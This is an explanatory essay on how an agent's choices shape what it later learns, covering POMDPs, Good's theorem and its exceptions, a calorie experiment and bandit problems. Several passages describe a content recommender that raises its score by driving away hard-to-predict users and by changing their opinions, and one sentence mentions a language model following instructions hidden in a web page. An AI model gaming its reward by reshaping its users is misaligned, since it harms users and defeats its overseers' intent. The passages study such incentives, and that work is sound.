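# How an agent's incentives change when its earlier choices determine its later information

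## How an action can change what an agent learns later

When an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, acts repeatedly, each action has an immediate payoff and often affects what evidence the agent will have for its next choice. Economists, statisticians, control engineers and computer scientists have studied this problem, most often as the exploration–exploitation trade-off, where exploration means taking an action partly for what the agent can learn from it. Depending on the payoffs, the agent may have reason to gather information, neglect it, avoid it, or alter its source.

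If a shop owner thinks a certain cheese will not sell and does not stock it, the till records cannot show that the owner is wrong, and the mistake could last twenty years. Stocking a little helps only partly, because recorded sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller. If the shop orders ten and sells ten, the records show ten, even if forty customers asked for it. Operations researchers call this loss of information censoring.

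More data of the same kind does not fill such a gap. *PASTA* (2025), a paper on choosing product ranges from past sales, gives the example of a seller who has offered products 1 and 2 separately but never together. Even with infinitely many of those records, the seller could not work out what the pair would earn. *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (2026) studies the obvious remedy, which is to offer customers a trial range before committing to a final one. But a trial has a cost, and whether it is worthwhile depends on choices the seller has yet to make.

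### The model

The standard way to write this down is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of repeated choice in which the agent sees only signals of the true state and its actions affect both the state and the signals. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe it with these parts:

- $S$, the states the world can be in, and $A$, the actions open to the agent;
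- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $\Omega$, the possible observations, and $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it carries a belief state $b$: a probability for each possible state, given everything it has done and observed. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it revises $b$ by Bayes' rule:

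$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old probabilities. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it is to produce the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly would gain nothing by going back over its full history, because the belief state already contains all the information in that history about the present state.

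The value of holding a belief follows from the Bellman equation:

$$V(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b_a^o)\Big]$$

Here $V(b)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from belief $b$ onwards, $b_a^o$ is the belief it will hold after doing $a$ and seeing $o$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The sum over $s$ is the immediate reward. The sum over $o$ makes an action's value depend on its effect on later beliefs. For each thing the agent might see, it works out what it would then believe and how well it could act on that belief. A myopic agent ignores the sum over $o$ and considers only the immediate reward.

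A practical reason to ignore an action's effect on later learning is that exact solutions quickly become unmanageable as problems grow. For problems without a last step, no algorithm can solve every case, as Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) recall in *Belief-State Engine*. Working systems therefore use approximations, and myopia takes about the least computation of any.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the equation with a small problem that researchers still use as a test case. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's position 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

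Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the door it favours is the safe one. Opening that door is worth $10p - 100(1-p)$, which is $110p - 100$. With no evidence, $p$ is 0.5 and opening is worth −45. One signal raises $p$ to 0.85 and the value to −6.5, still worse than paying 1 to listen again. After two agreeing signals,

$$p = \frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and opening is worth about +6.7. *Convex Is Back* (2025), a paper on training neural networks to solve POMDPs, gives the rule for an agent with a single move left: open if the expected reward beats the reward for listening. With these payoffs the bar is $p = 0.9$.

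An agent that could listen only once and then make one more move would leave both doors shut whatever it heard. The first signal is useful only because the agent needs it to reach a second. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, for an agent that starts with no evidence favoring either door, the best long-run policy is to keep listening until it has two more signals for one side than for the other. This takes about 2.7 listens on average before opening a door, so each round nets roughly 4 points without discounting, compared with −45 for a blind guess.

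To see the future term at work, suppose the agent already has two agreeing signals and exactly two moves left, again without discounting.

| Move now | Immediate payoff | Expected payoff of the last move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the favoured door | +6.7 | −1.0 | 5.7 |
| Listen again | −1.0 | +7.6 | 6.6 |

A myopic agent opens a door immediately. This relocates the tiger and returns the agent's belief to 50:50, so its best last move is to listen, even though it can no longer use what it hears. If it listens first, it can still change its mind and leave both doors closed when the third signal disagrees, which happens about one time in six. An agent that couldn't hear the signal would get 5.7 in either order. The extra 0.9 from listening first is the value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from seeing a signal before choosing.

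A myopic agent can sometimes do as well as an optimal one, even in this problem. In the long-run version, the myopic agent waits for $p$ to pass 0.9 and so opens at a lead of two, exactly as the optimal agent does. When listening is only 65% reliable, however, the myopic agent opens at a lead of four, while the optimal agent waits for a lead of five.

### Changing the world and changing the view of it

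In the tiger problem, listening changes what the agent knows but doesn't move the tiger. Few actions outside textbook problems affect only the agent's knowledge. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since "every action has both types of effect". For example, stopping to ask for directions delays a robot, and driving on may reveal, through a crash, that it was in a dead end.

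They also work through a milder case, in which a robot is in a corridor of four squares. The goal square looks different from the other three, which look identical, and the robot is equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. The probability that it is in the westernmost square drops from a third to a tenth, so a move meant to reach the goal also gives the robot information about its location.

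In the equations, an action changes the world through $T$ and changes what the agent observes of it through $O$. In practice, these effects are easy to confuse from the records alone because both appear later as a change in the data. When a shop cuts its order, it records fewer sales even though demand hasn't changed. When a recommendation system changes what people like, the change in its click records reflects a real change in preferences.

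### Gathering, neglecting, avoiding, altering

Gathering means giving up some payoff now for better evidence later, as the agent does when it listens. Retailers have reason to do the same by over-ordering. *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* considers a seller of perishable goods who must order before knowing demand and who observes only sales. Only what the seller has learned carries over from one period to the next. Earlier work had shown that, under fairly general conditions, such a seller should order more than today's profit alone would justify. *Learning Consumer Tastes Through Dynamic Assortments* similarly proves that the best product range to offer is never less informative than the one that looks most profitable today.

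Neglect is leaving evidence uncollected, either because it isn't worth collecting or because the agent ignores its later value. It can do little harm. In *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, the myopic seller almost surely ends up at the right order, and the loss before then is often a fraction of a percentage point. The loss becomes material only if the seller starts out very unsure about the pattern of demand, demand itself is not very noisy, and the myopic order often sells out. The seller loses considerably more from not seeing missed sales than from myopia, so a shop would probably gain more by recording the sales it missed than by planning its orders cleverly. These results don't apply to the cheese example, because the seller in the model always orders something, whereas a shop with no stock records no sales at any level of demand.

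An agent avoids information when it would turn down a free signal or pay not to receive it. This cannot happen in the tiger problem, because the agent can ignore whatever it hears. The theorem that free information never hurts an agent of this kind depends on that ability. Avoidance requires some other condition, such as another party who reacts to what the agent finds out. For example, a branch manager may well prefer that no sales trial take place if the results must go to a head office that is looking for branches to close.

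An agent alters its source of information when it changes either what its signals are about or the instrument that produces them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to guess.

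### Incentives and by-products

A recommender's audience may narrow even when the recommender has no incentive to narrow it, and a shop may stop learning about a market just because it stocks other products. The question in every such case is therefore whether the system narrowed or changed its data because it had an incentive to, or only as a by-product of doing something else.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the learning method, given enough capacity and training, would find the behaviour more often than by chance; otherwise it is hidden. It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. For the recommender, an incentive to drive users away is present whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden if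 the training method doesn't account for how recommendations change the audience. Changing the method can reveal it, even if the scoring stays the same.

Good behaviour is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, since a learner may lack the capacity, data or luck to pursue a revealed one. Likewise, the absence of useful behaviour is weak evidence that there is no incentive for it. Chattopadhayay and Halder had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, play the tiger problem 40 times. Starting from a single signal, it opened a door at once in every run and met the tiger in eight, for an average score of −12. Keeping a running summary of its beliefs in words made no difference. Yet the model had an incentive to listen. Even the myopic rule called for listening, because the probability after one signal was 0.85, below the 0.9 needed to open a door. When a separate program computed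 the probabilities and showed them to the same model, it listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 runs. A further 25 runs of that set-up gave only 21 correct choices, so the improvement in results is less certain than the change in behaviour.

In this vocabulary, "pursued" describes only what a system does, so the term still applies when a system does the rewarded thing for an unrelated reason. Identifying the reason requires a stricter test, and there are two useful attempts at one.

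Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a causal diagram of the agent's decision, the things it affects and the agent's utility, then look for a path from the decision, through some variable, to the utility. If users' opinions lie on such a path for a recommender rewarded for clicks, it may have reason to change those opinions to get more clicks, which they call an instrumental control incentive. If its best policy changes opinions but opinions don't affect its score, there is no such incentive and the change is a side-effect. They suggest rewarding the recommender instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. This removes the path from altered opinions to reward, though opinions can still change. Because the method needs only the structure of the diagram, it can be used widely but cannot distinguish strong incentives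 from weak ones.

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended an outcome, roughly, if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. The destruction of the car was a by-product, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be wrecked regardless.

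The test also applies to lost data. A manager takes a cheese off the shelf, and its sales figures stop. If the figures would have stopped even with the cheese on sale, would the manager still have preferred to give the space to a better earner? If so, the missing figures were a by-product. If the manager would have been just as happy to keep selling the cheese, it was removed in order to stop the figures. The test is hard to apply because somebody has to find out what the agent would do in the altered situation, and a log of past behaviour covers only the situation that occurred. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour matches its own reasons if it adapts optimally to such changes, which is a demanding condition for any trained system.

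Theory can show that an incentive exists under stated assumptions, and a simulation can show whether a particular learning method reveals it in an environment whose rules the researchers wrote. An experiment on a real system can show whether the system acts on the incentive when researchers vary the reward for the behaviour. Records from a deployed system can show that its data narrowed or shifted, but on their own they seldom show why.

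## When free information helps, and when an agent would refuse it

An agent that maximises expected utility never does worse on average by looking at a free signal before it chooses, and it does better whenever the signal might change its choice. This is the best-known result about the incentive to gather information, and philosophers call it Good's theorem, after a short note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Leonard Savage had already proved a form of it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson proved it in the journal *Mind* in 1931. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s on two manuscript pages that he never published.

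### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may open only one. If it picks at random, it wins 5 on average. Now suppose it can first check a free signal that identifies the right box 80% of the time. If it opens the box the signal indicates, it wins 8 on average, so the signal is worth 3.

For the general case, let $\Pr(e)$ be the probability that looking produces signal $e$, and $EU(a \mid e)$ the expected utility of act $a$ once the agent has seen $e$. An agent that chooses now must settle on one act, whatever the signal would have been:

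$$\text{Now} = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \Pr(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

An agent that looks first can pick a different act after each signal:

$$\text{Look} = \sum_{e} \Pr(e)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid e)$$

The best act without looking, $a^*$, is still available after every signal, so the best act after $e$ is worth at least as much as $a^*$ is after $e$. Multiplying both values by $\Pr(e)$ and summing over all the signals shows that Look, the average of the maxima, is never below Now, the maximum of the average. In the box example, the left box is worth 8 after a signal for left and 2 after a signal for right, which averages 5, and the right box also averages 5. The better box is worth 8 after either signal, so choosing after looking averages 8.

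The gain is zero unless some signal would make the agent switch from $a^*$ to another action. If the agent starts out 90% sure that the money is on the left, a signal for the right still leaves it about 69% sure of the left. It opens the left box either way, so it gains nothing by looking. So an agent that passes up free information hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that looking will turn out well. In an example from Pettigrew, a person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they would stay in. If they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they get 6, which is less than the 8 they would have got by staying in. Asking about the rain was still a good idea beforehand, because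 it raised the expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

Ramsey's version of the argument uses a graph. The value of the best act, plotted against the agent's probability $p$ that the money is on the left, is a V, $10\max(p, 1-p)$, with its lowest point at even odds. A signal moves the agent's probability up or down, to 0.8 or 0.2 in the example, but the average of the probabilities it might end up with is the one it started with. Because the graph bends upwards, the average value at the end points is at least the value at the start. Skyrms uses the same idea to show that the signal need not be a clear-cut fact. The agent may have no words for what it will experience, or may only be going to think the matter over. But it must trust the result, which means that on the supposition that it will become 80% sure of something, it must now be 80% sure of it.

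### Comparing two signals

Good's theorem compares a signal with no signal, but agents often have to choose between sources. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell gave a way to rank them. Signal A is more informative than signal B if adding noise to A can produce B, but not the reverse. Formally, let $\sigma_A(e \mid s)$ be the probability that A yields $e$ when the true state is $s$. Then B is a "garbling" of A if there are probabilities $g(f \mid e)$, the same in every state, for which

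$$\sigma_B(f \mid s) = \sum_{e} g(f \mid e)\,\sigma_A(e \mid s).$$

If $g$ could vary with the state, the noise would itself carry information.

Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, illustrates this with two weather forecasts, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Someone who has the better forecast can reverse it at random one time in eight, which makes it right with probability $0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.8$. They can therefore do anything that a user of the worse forecast can do. No amount of noise turns the worse forecast into the better one. Blackwell proved that a signal B is a garbling of a signal A if and only if every expected-utility maximiser, whatever its stakes and prior beliefs, does at least as well with A as with B. Good's theorem is a special case, since an empty signal is a garbling of any other.

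The shop's sales records fit this scheme. An owner who orders twenty cheeses can work out from the sales how many would have sold from an order of ten. The larger order is therefore more informative in Blackwell's sense, whatever the owner believes about demand.

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked by how informative they are. With three boxes, one signal might reveal whether the money is in the first and another whether it is in the second. Which signal is better depends on the bets open to the agent. The ranking also depends on what the agent wants to learn. Ye notes that the 90% forecast is more informative than the 80% forecast about the weather, but less informative about what the 80% forecaster will predict.

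### What the proof takes for granted

Nobody disputes the algebra. The exceptions come from cases where one of these assumptions fails:

- The information is free, and having it does not change what any act pays.
- Looking neither influences the state of the world nor gives evidence about it, apart from the signal itself.
- The agent has one exact probability for each possibility, these probabilities are countably additive (a condition on infinite lists of possibilities), and the agent ranks acts by expected utility.
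- The possible signals exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it has received.
- The agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then act on the preferences it has now.

### When knowing or looking changes the payoff

The simplest exception is in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, which adapts it from earlier work. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense, and is offered a free plot summary that names the villain. After reading the summary, the reader would choose the biography, but would enjoy it less than the unspoilt novel. Skyrms has an older example, from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry. He is sure it's dry because he lit it earlier to check, but the test used up the match.

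Defenders of the theorem usually reply that the information in such cases was never free. The summary spoils the reader's suspense, and the test makes Costello lose the match. Once the agent counts these losses, it faces an ordinary trade-off between a better choice and what it gives up to make it. This reply seems right for these two cases, but it works less well when the signal itself is harmless.

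In a case that Schwarz calls Rain, an agent may look out of the window before choosing between a black box and a white one. A reliable predictor has already guessed whether it would look. If she guessed that it would, she put \$1 in the black box, and if she guessed that it wouldn't, she put \$2 in the white box. The agent considers the two guesses equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, worth \$1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and takes the black box. But looking doesn't change her earlier guess, so from the agent's standpoint before looking, the black box is worth only 50 cents on average. Looking lowers the expected payoff because the agent learns that it has looked, whatever the weather.

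That verdict assumes causal decision theory, which values an act only for what it causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act indicates, and it has its own exception, based on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box for free, and a warning that the predictor is just as accurate for people who receive the offer.

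An evidential decision theorist would refuse to peek. Whatever she saw, she would then take both boxes to get the extra \$1,000, and an agent who takes both has probably found the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value of taking only the opaque box without peeking is \$990,000, compared with \$11,000 for peeking. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether or not she peeks, so she has no reason to refuse.

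Skyrms concluded that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory and holds for causal decision theory. Pettigrew reports a sharper result that Michael Nielsen published in 2024. Within a broad family of decision theories, only one kind of causal theory guarantees that the value of free information is never negative. Rain does not refute this, because Nielsen's proof compares learning a fact with not learning it, whereas in Rain the agent learns an extra fact about the predictor merely by deciding to look.

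In another of Schwarz's cases, the agent's own whim is the best evidence available. A psychologist has put \$1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would pick if nothing favoured either. Somebody offers the agent a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be accurate. An agent that reads the note follows it and expects 90 cents, whereas one that leaves it unread picks the box the psychologist predicted and expects \$1.

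Predictors are rare, but people often react to what an agent knows. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* retells a game by the economist Martin Osborne. Two players face two equally likely states, and neither knows which one holds. If the first player cooperates, the second has a safe move worth 2 and two gambles, each of which pays 3 in a different state and nothing in the other. When she doesn't know the state, she plays safe because a gamble averages only 1.5. The first player can count on this, so he cooperates and both get 2. If she learns the state, she will always pick the winning gamble, which would leave him with nothing if he cooperated. When he knows she has learned it, he protects himself with a different move, and her payoff falls to at most 1.5.

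Osborne held that this can happen only in games, because a lone decision-maker can ignore unwelcome information. Savage had similarly argued that a person is always "free to ignore the observation". Wheeler disagrees, and he also uses his example to answer the reply about hidden costs.

### Imprecise probabilities and other departures from the standard theory

People often have no exact probability for an event. Wheeler supposes that somebody puts the chance that Germany wins the next World Cup anywhere between 10% and 90%. This person can either pay 50 cents to walk away or take a bet that also depends on a fair coin toss. The bet wins €1 if the two results match (heads and a German win, or tails and a German loss) and loses €1 if they don't. The probability of a match is exactly one half whatever Germany's chances are, so the bet has an expected value of zero, which is better than paying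 50 cents.

Now suppose the agent sees the coin before choosing. After heads, the bet wins only if Germany wins, and after tails, only if Germany loses. Either way, the probability of winning the bet is now somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Statisticians call this widening of a probability "dilation". If the agent judges each option by the worst expected value in the range, the bet is now worth −80 cents to it, so it pays the 50 cents however the coin landed. Because the agent foresees this, it prefers not to see the coin.

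Here, observing the coin is free, spoils no pleasure, alerts no opponent and leaves the stakes unchanged. A defender could still say the information isn't free because it leads the agent to a worse later choice, but that reply would fit any possible exception and explain none of them.

A better defence is to blame the worst-case rule. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules. They prefer rules that only permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require the agent to avoid it. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the agent's prediction. Ignoring information is less demanding than refusing it, but only for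 an agent that can ignore what it has seen.

Unusual caution about risk can have the same effect even when the probabilities are exact. Ye gives an example using the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility. The agent takes the worst outcome as its starting point and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of that improvement's probability instead of the probability itself. It has to choose between two lotteries:

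| | Probability 1/6 | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent scores the first lottery at about 0.28 and the second at about 0.14, so without more information it takes the first. Suppose it can find out for free whether the outcome in the last column has occurred. If it has, both lotteries pay nothing. If it hasn't, the scores become 1.11 and 1.22, and the agent switches to the second. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing the second lottery, which the agent considers half as good as the first before it finds out.

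Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that an agent may refuse free information if its probabilities are not countably additive. Neth notes this result in *Rational Aversion to Information*, in a survey of cases where agents refuse free information. Probabilities are countably additive if the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true always equals the sum of their individual probabilities. A uniform choice among all the positive whole numbers violates this, because each number would have probability zero but the total would have to be one.

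Suppose two numbers, X and Y, are chosen this way, and the agent thinks either is equally likely to be larger. Whatever value of X it sees, only finitely many values of Y are smaller, and each has probability zero, so it becomes certain that Y is larger. It would then pay 90 cents for a \$1 bet on Y that it valued at 50 cents before looking, so it has reason not to look. The case needs infinitely many possibilities and has little bearing on practical choices. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld used it to show the theorem's limits. The only theory they knew of that always rules out paying to avoid free data was Bayesian decision theory with a single, countably additive prior.

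### Inexact evidence

The next exception keeps exact probabilities and expected utility. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock face with one hand that can point in any of sixty directions. A glance locates the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even when it is odd. Likewise, if the position is even, the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd.

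Suppose the viewer is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying \$1 if the position is odd and the other paying \$1 if it is even. Before looking, the viewer values each bet at 50 cents and declines both. After looking, the viewer would value one of them at 67 cents and buy it, but that bet always loses. The viewer can work this out in advance, and so should choose not to look.

The viewer can't correct for the bias, because a glance is not precise enough to show them where their own margin of error lies. If they knew that their evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", they could infer that the hand was at 53, the only position that yields that evidence. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, which would mean that the story's description of the glance is wrong. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle that dispute, but they argue that a principle which depends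 on it can't be the platitude it appears to be.

They also concede that the case depends on a particular kind of blur. If the viewer is most confident in the true position, for example giving it 80% and the positions on either side 10% each, the glance is useful. The problem arises only when each neighbouring position gets more than 25%. It doesn't arise in a POMDP, because the agent can tell exactly which observation it has received.

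The same problem can arise in a more ordinary case, without blurred vision. Pettigrew has a handkerchief in his pocket that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If asked, he will answer "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. A gamble pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Its average payoff is −1/3, so the agent should decline. But an agent that takes either answer at face value will raise its probability of teal to a half and value the gamble at 0.5. It will therefore always gamble after asking, and lose on average. Pettigrew's answers are true, but the agent is wrong to ignore how he chose them. An agent that took this into account would know that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and the theorem would hold for it again.

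Researchers disagree about how to value looking in these cases. Skyrms and others average what the agent will *expect* to gain after looking, which makes the glance at the clock worthwhile, since the bet will then seem good. Pettigrew averages what the agent will actually gain, judged by the agent's beliefs before looking. His measure gives the more sensible answer here, because the viewer knows in advance that every bet will lose.

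### An agent that does not trust its later self

Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will handle the information correctly. Neth argues that few agents should be certain of this. Whether an agent will update by Bayes' rule is an empirical question about the future, and an event such as a stroke could prevent it. Even an agent that always updates correctly may reasonably doubt that it will.

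In one of his examples, two horses are equally likely to win, and a bet on either wins \$1 or loses \$2. Without more information, the best choice is not to bet. An accurate weather report would make one horse 75% likely to win, so a bet on that horse would gain 25 cents on average. But suppose the bettor might misread the report and back the other horse, a bet that loses \$1.25 on average. If the chance of that mistake is more than one in six, the bettor is better off not hearing the report. A language model that may follow instructions hidden in a page it reads has a similar reason not to open the page.

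Some philosophers and economists object to rivals of expected utility theory because those theories sometimes recommend refusing free information. Neth's result weakens that objection, since expected utility theory recommends the same to anyone who isn't sure they will update correctly. In an example Skyrms takes from Homer, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, though he thinks they will be just as dangerous. So he arranges not to hear the song, or at least not to be able to act on it.

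An agent can also reason perfectly and still distrust its later self, because that self will have different preferences. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study a person with time-inconsistent preferences who can consume something that affects their future welfare. Free sampling would reveal the size of that effect, but a person who cannot commit to future choices may stop sampling before learning it.

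A small example shows why. At some later date, consuming will bring a pleasure of 1, followed by a harm of 3 with probability 0.7 or 1.5 with probability 0.3. The self that decides on that date will count the future harm at half its size. The earlier self gives the pleasure and the harm equal weight, because both lie in the future.

| What the later self knows | Cost as it feels to the later self | Choice | Net value to the earlier self |
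|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average cost 2.55) | 1.275 | Abstain | 0 |
| The cost is 3 | 1.5 | Abstain | 0 |
| The cost is 1.5 | 0.75 | Consume | −0.5 |

With probability 0.3, information leads to a choice that the earlier self counts as a loss of 0.5, and it never leads to a gain. So the earlier self would give up as much as 0.15 to keep the later one ignorant. This refusal depends on the smaller cost, 1.5, being between 1 and 2, the only range where the two selves disagree. If the smaller cost were 0.5, both would want to consume on learning it, and the earlier self would welcome the information.

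The later self has no such reason to stay ignorant. By its own reckoning it gains 0.25 from consuming when the cost is 1.5, so it would accept the information if offered it at the moment of choice. Ignorance restrains the later self only if the earlier self decides what the later one can find out. Carrillo and Mariotti model the selves as a chain in which each passes its knowledge to the next. They prove that every outcome with this kind of ignorance leaves some selves better off and none worse off than if the person learned everything.

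A firm enough commitment would remove the reason to refuse free information. Ye proves a version of the theorem for "resolute" agents, which follow the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived. A resolute viewer still declines both bets after glancing at the clock, and a resolute bettor keeps the World Cup bet after seeing Wheeler's coin. If the earlier self could bind the later self to abstain, it would lose nothing by letting the later self know the cost. Commitment doesn't help the reader of the crime novel, because it can't restore the suspense. Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation is correct only for agents that can carry on as if they hadn't seen it.

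Ahmed and Salow recommend that an agent make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. They propose this rule in place of "look before you leap". Looking is usually one way to follow it, but sometimes there are others. For example, a bettor who programmed a machine to read the clock exactly and place the right bet would profit without learning the time.

### The calorie experiment

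People do turn down free information they could use. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2013) invited 148 people in the Stockholm area to fill in a survey over lunch. Each chose between chicken with bulgur and roast beef with glass noodles. They knew one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which, and an earlier focus group had been unable to tell.

After everyone had chosen a meal, the researchers told the 55 people in the control group which meal was which. The other 93 could pick up either of two folded sheets, one with the answer and one without. Everyone could then change meals. The researchers weighed the leftovers to estimate how much each person had eaten.

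Of the 93 people with a choice, 54 (58%) took the sheet without the answer. The effect on eating shows most clearly among those who had first picked the 900-calorie meal, the chicken:

| First choice was the 900-calorie meal | People | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, all told | 36 | 558 |
| Offered the information | 56 | 676 |
| – of whom accepted | 27 | 546 |
| – of whom declined | 29 | 798 |

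The more useful comparison is between everyone offered the information and everyone told it. Comparing those who declined with those who accepted shows little, because people who don't care about calories would both skip the sheet and eat more. If the offered and told groups were otherwise alike, the 29 who declined would have eaten about 570 calories on average had someone told them, roughly 230 fewer than they did. The information would therefore have changed what many of them ate, so indifference to a useless fact can't fully explain why they declined.

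The self-discipline that Carrillo and Mariotti describe doesn't explain the diners' refusal either. In their account ignorance leads a person to consume less, but among the diners it went with eating more. The diners also decided about the information at the table, when they had no later self to restrain because they were about to eat. Thunström and colleagues propose guilt instead. In their model a diner feels guilty about eating more of an unhealthy meal than they think they should, and feels less guilty if they don't know that the meal is unhealthy. Present bias alone gives such a diner no reason to refuse the information. Ignorance must also relieve some of the guilt, so that it serves as an excuse. On this account the information wasn't really free, because it could add to the diners' guilt, so the old reply to supposed exceptions fits them better than it fits Wheeler's coin.

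The evidence for guilt in particular is weak because the researchers did not measure it. They used sex and age as stand-ins, citing earlier findings that women and younger people feel guiltier about unhealthy food. Women were 38 percentage points less likely than men to decline the information, and the likelihood of declining rose by 2.5 points with each year of age. But under the model, people more prone to guilt could decline either more or less often, so neither pattern tests the model. The researchers measured present bias with two hypothetical questions about money, and this measure predicted refusal only after they dropped five outlying answers, leaving 74 people in the analysis.

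Diners also picked up their sheets in view of others, which the researchers expected to discourage refusal. Being told the calorie count unasked may work partly as a hint to eat less, in which case the figure of 230 calories overstates the effect of the information alone. A more direct test of the motive would vary what a diner gains from not knowing. If people declined the information just as often when their meal and portion were already fixed, they could not be doing so to have an excuse to overeat.

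## Why a rational learner can stop learning too early

An agent can stay permanently ignorant even if it would never refuse information that required no sacrifice. It gets most of its evidence by acting, and the most informative action is often not the one that seems to offer the highest reward. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict for automatic controllers and called it dual control. When a machine's behavior is uncertain, its controller must steer it as well as current information allows, but must also probe it in order to steer better later. Similarly, a driver in an unfamiliar car might brake harder than necessary to learn how the brakes respond.

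Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which finds the best plan by working backwards from later choices, could in principle give the ideal mix of steering and probing. The exact calculation is usually too large to carry out, as it is for POMDPs in general, so engineers use simpler controllers that add a deliberate test signal. But even a controller that could compute the ideal mix might stop probing before it had learned how the machine behaves.

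### The two-armed bandit

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces two levers, doesn't know how well each one pays, and learns about a lever only by pulling it.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild pointed out that a shop choosing between two prices is often in the same position as the gambler. He proved that a seller who values later profits less than earlier ones may settle on the wrong price forever, even when following the best possible policy.

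Suppose a seller knows that every customer will pay 0.50 for a product, and thinks it equally likely that 70% or 30% of customers will pay 1. Charging 0.50 earns 0.50 per customer and teaches the seller nothing. Charging 1 earns an average of either 0.70 or 0.30 per customer, and each sale or refusal is evidence about which percentage is right. If the seller gives each customer's payment 90% of the weight of the previous customer's, the best policy is to charge 1 until refusals outnumber sales by two, and 0.50 from then on. At that point the seller gives the 70% figure a probability of only 16%, so more trials would cost more than they are likely to bring in.

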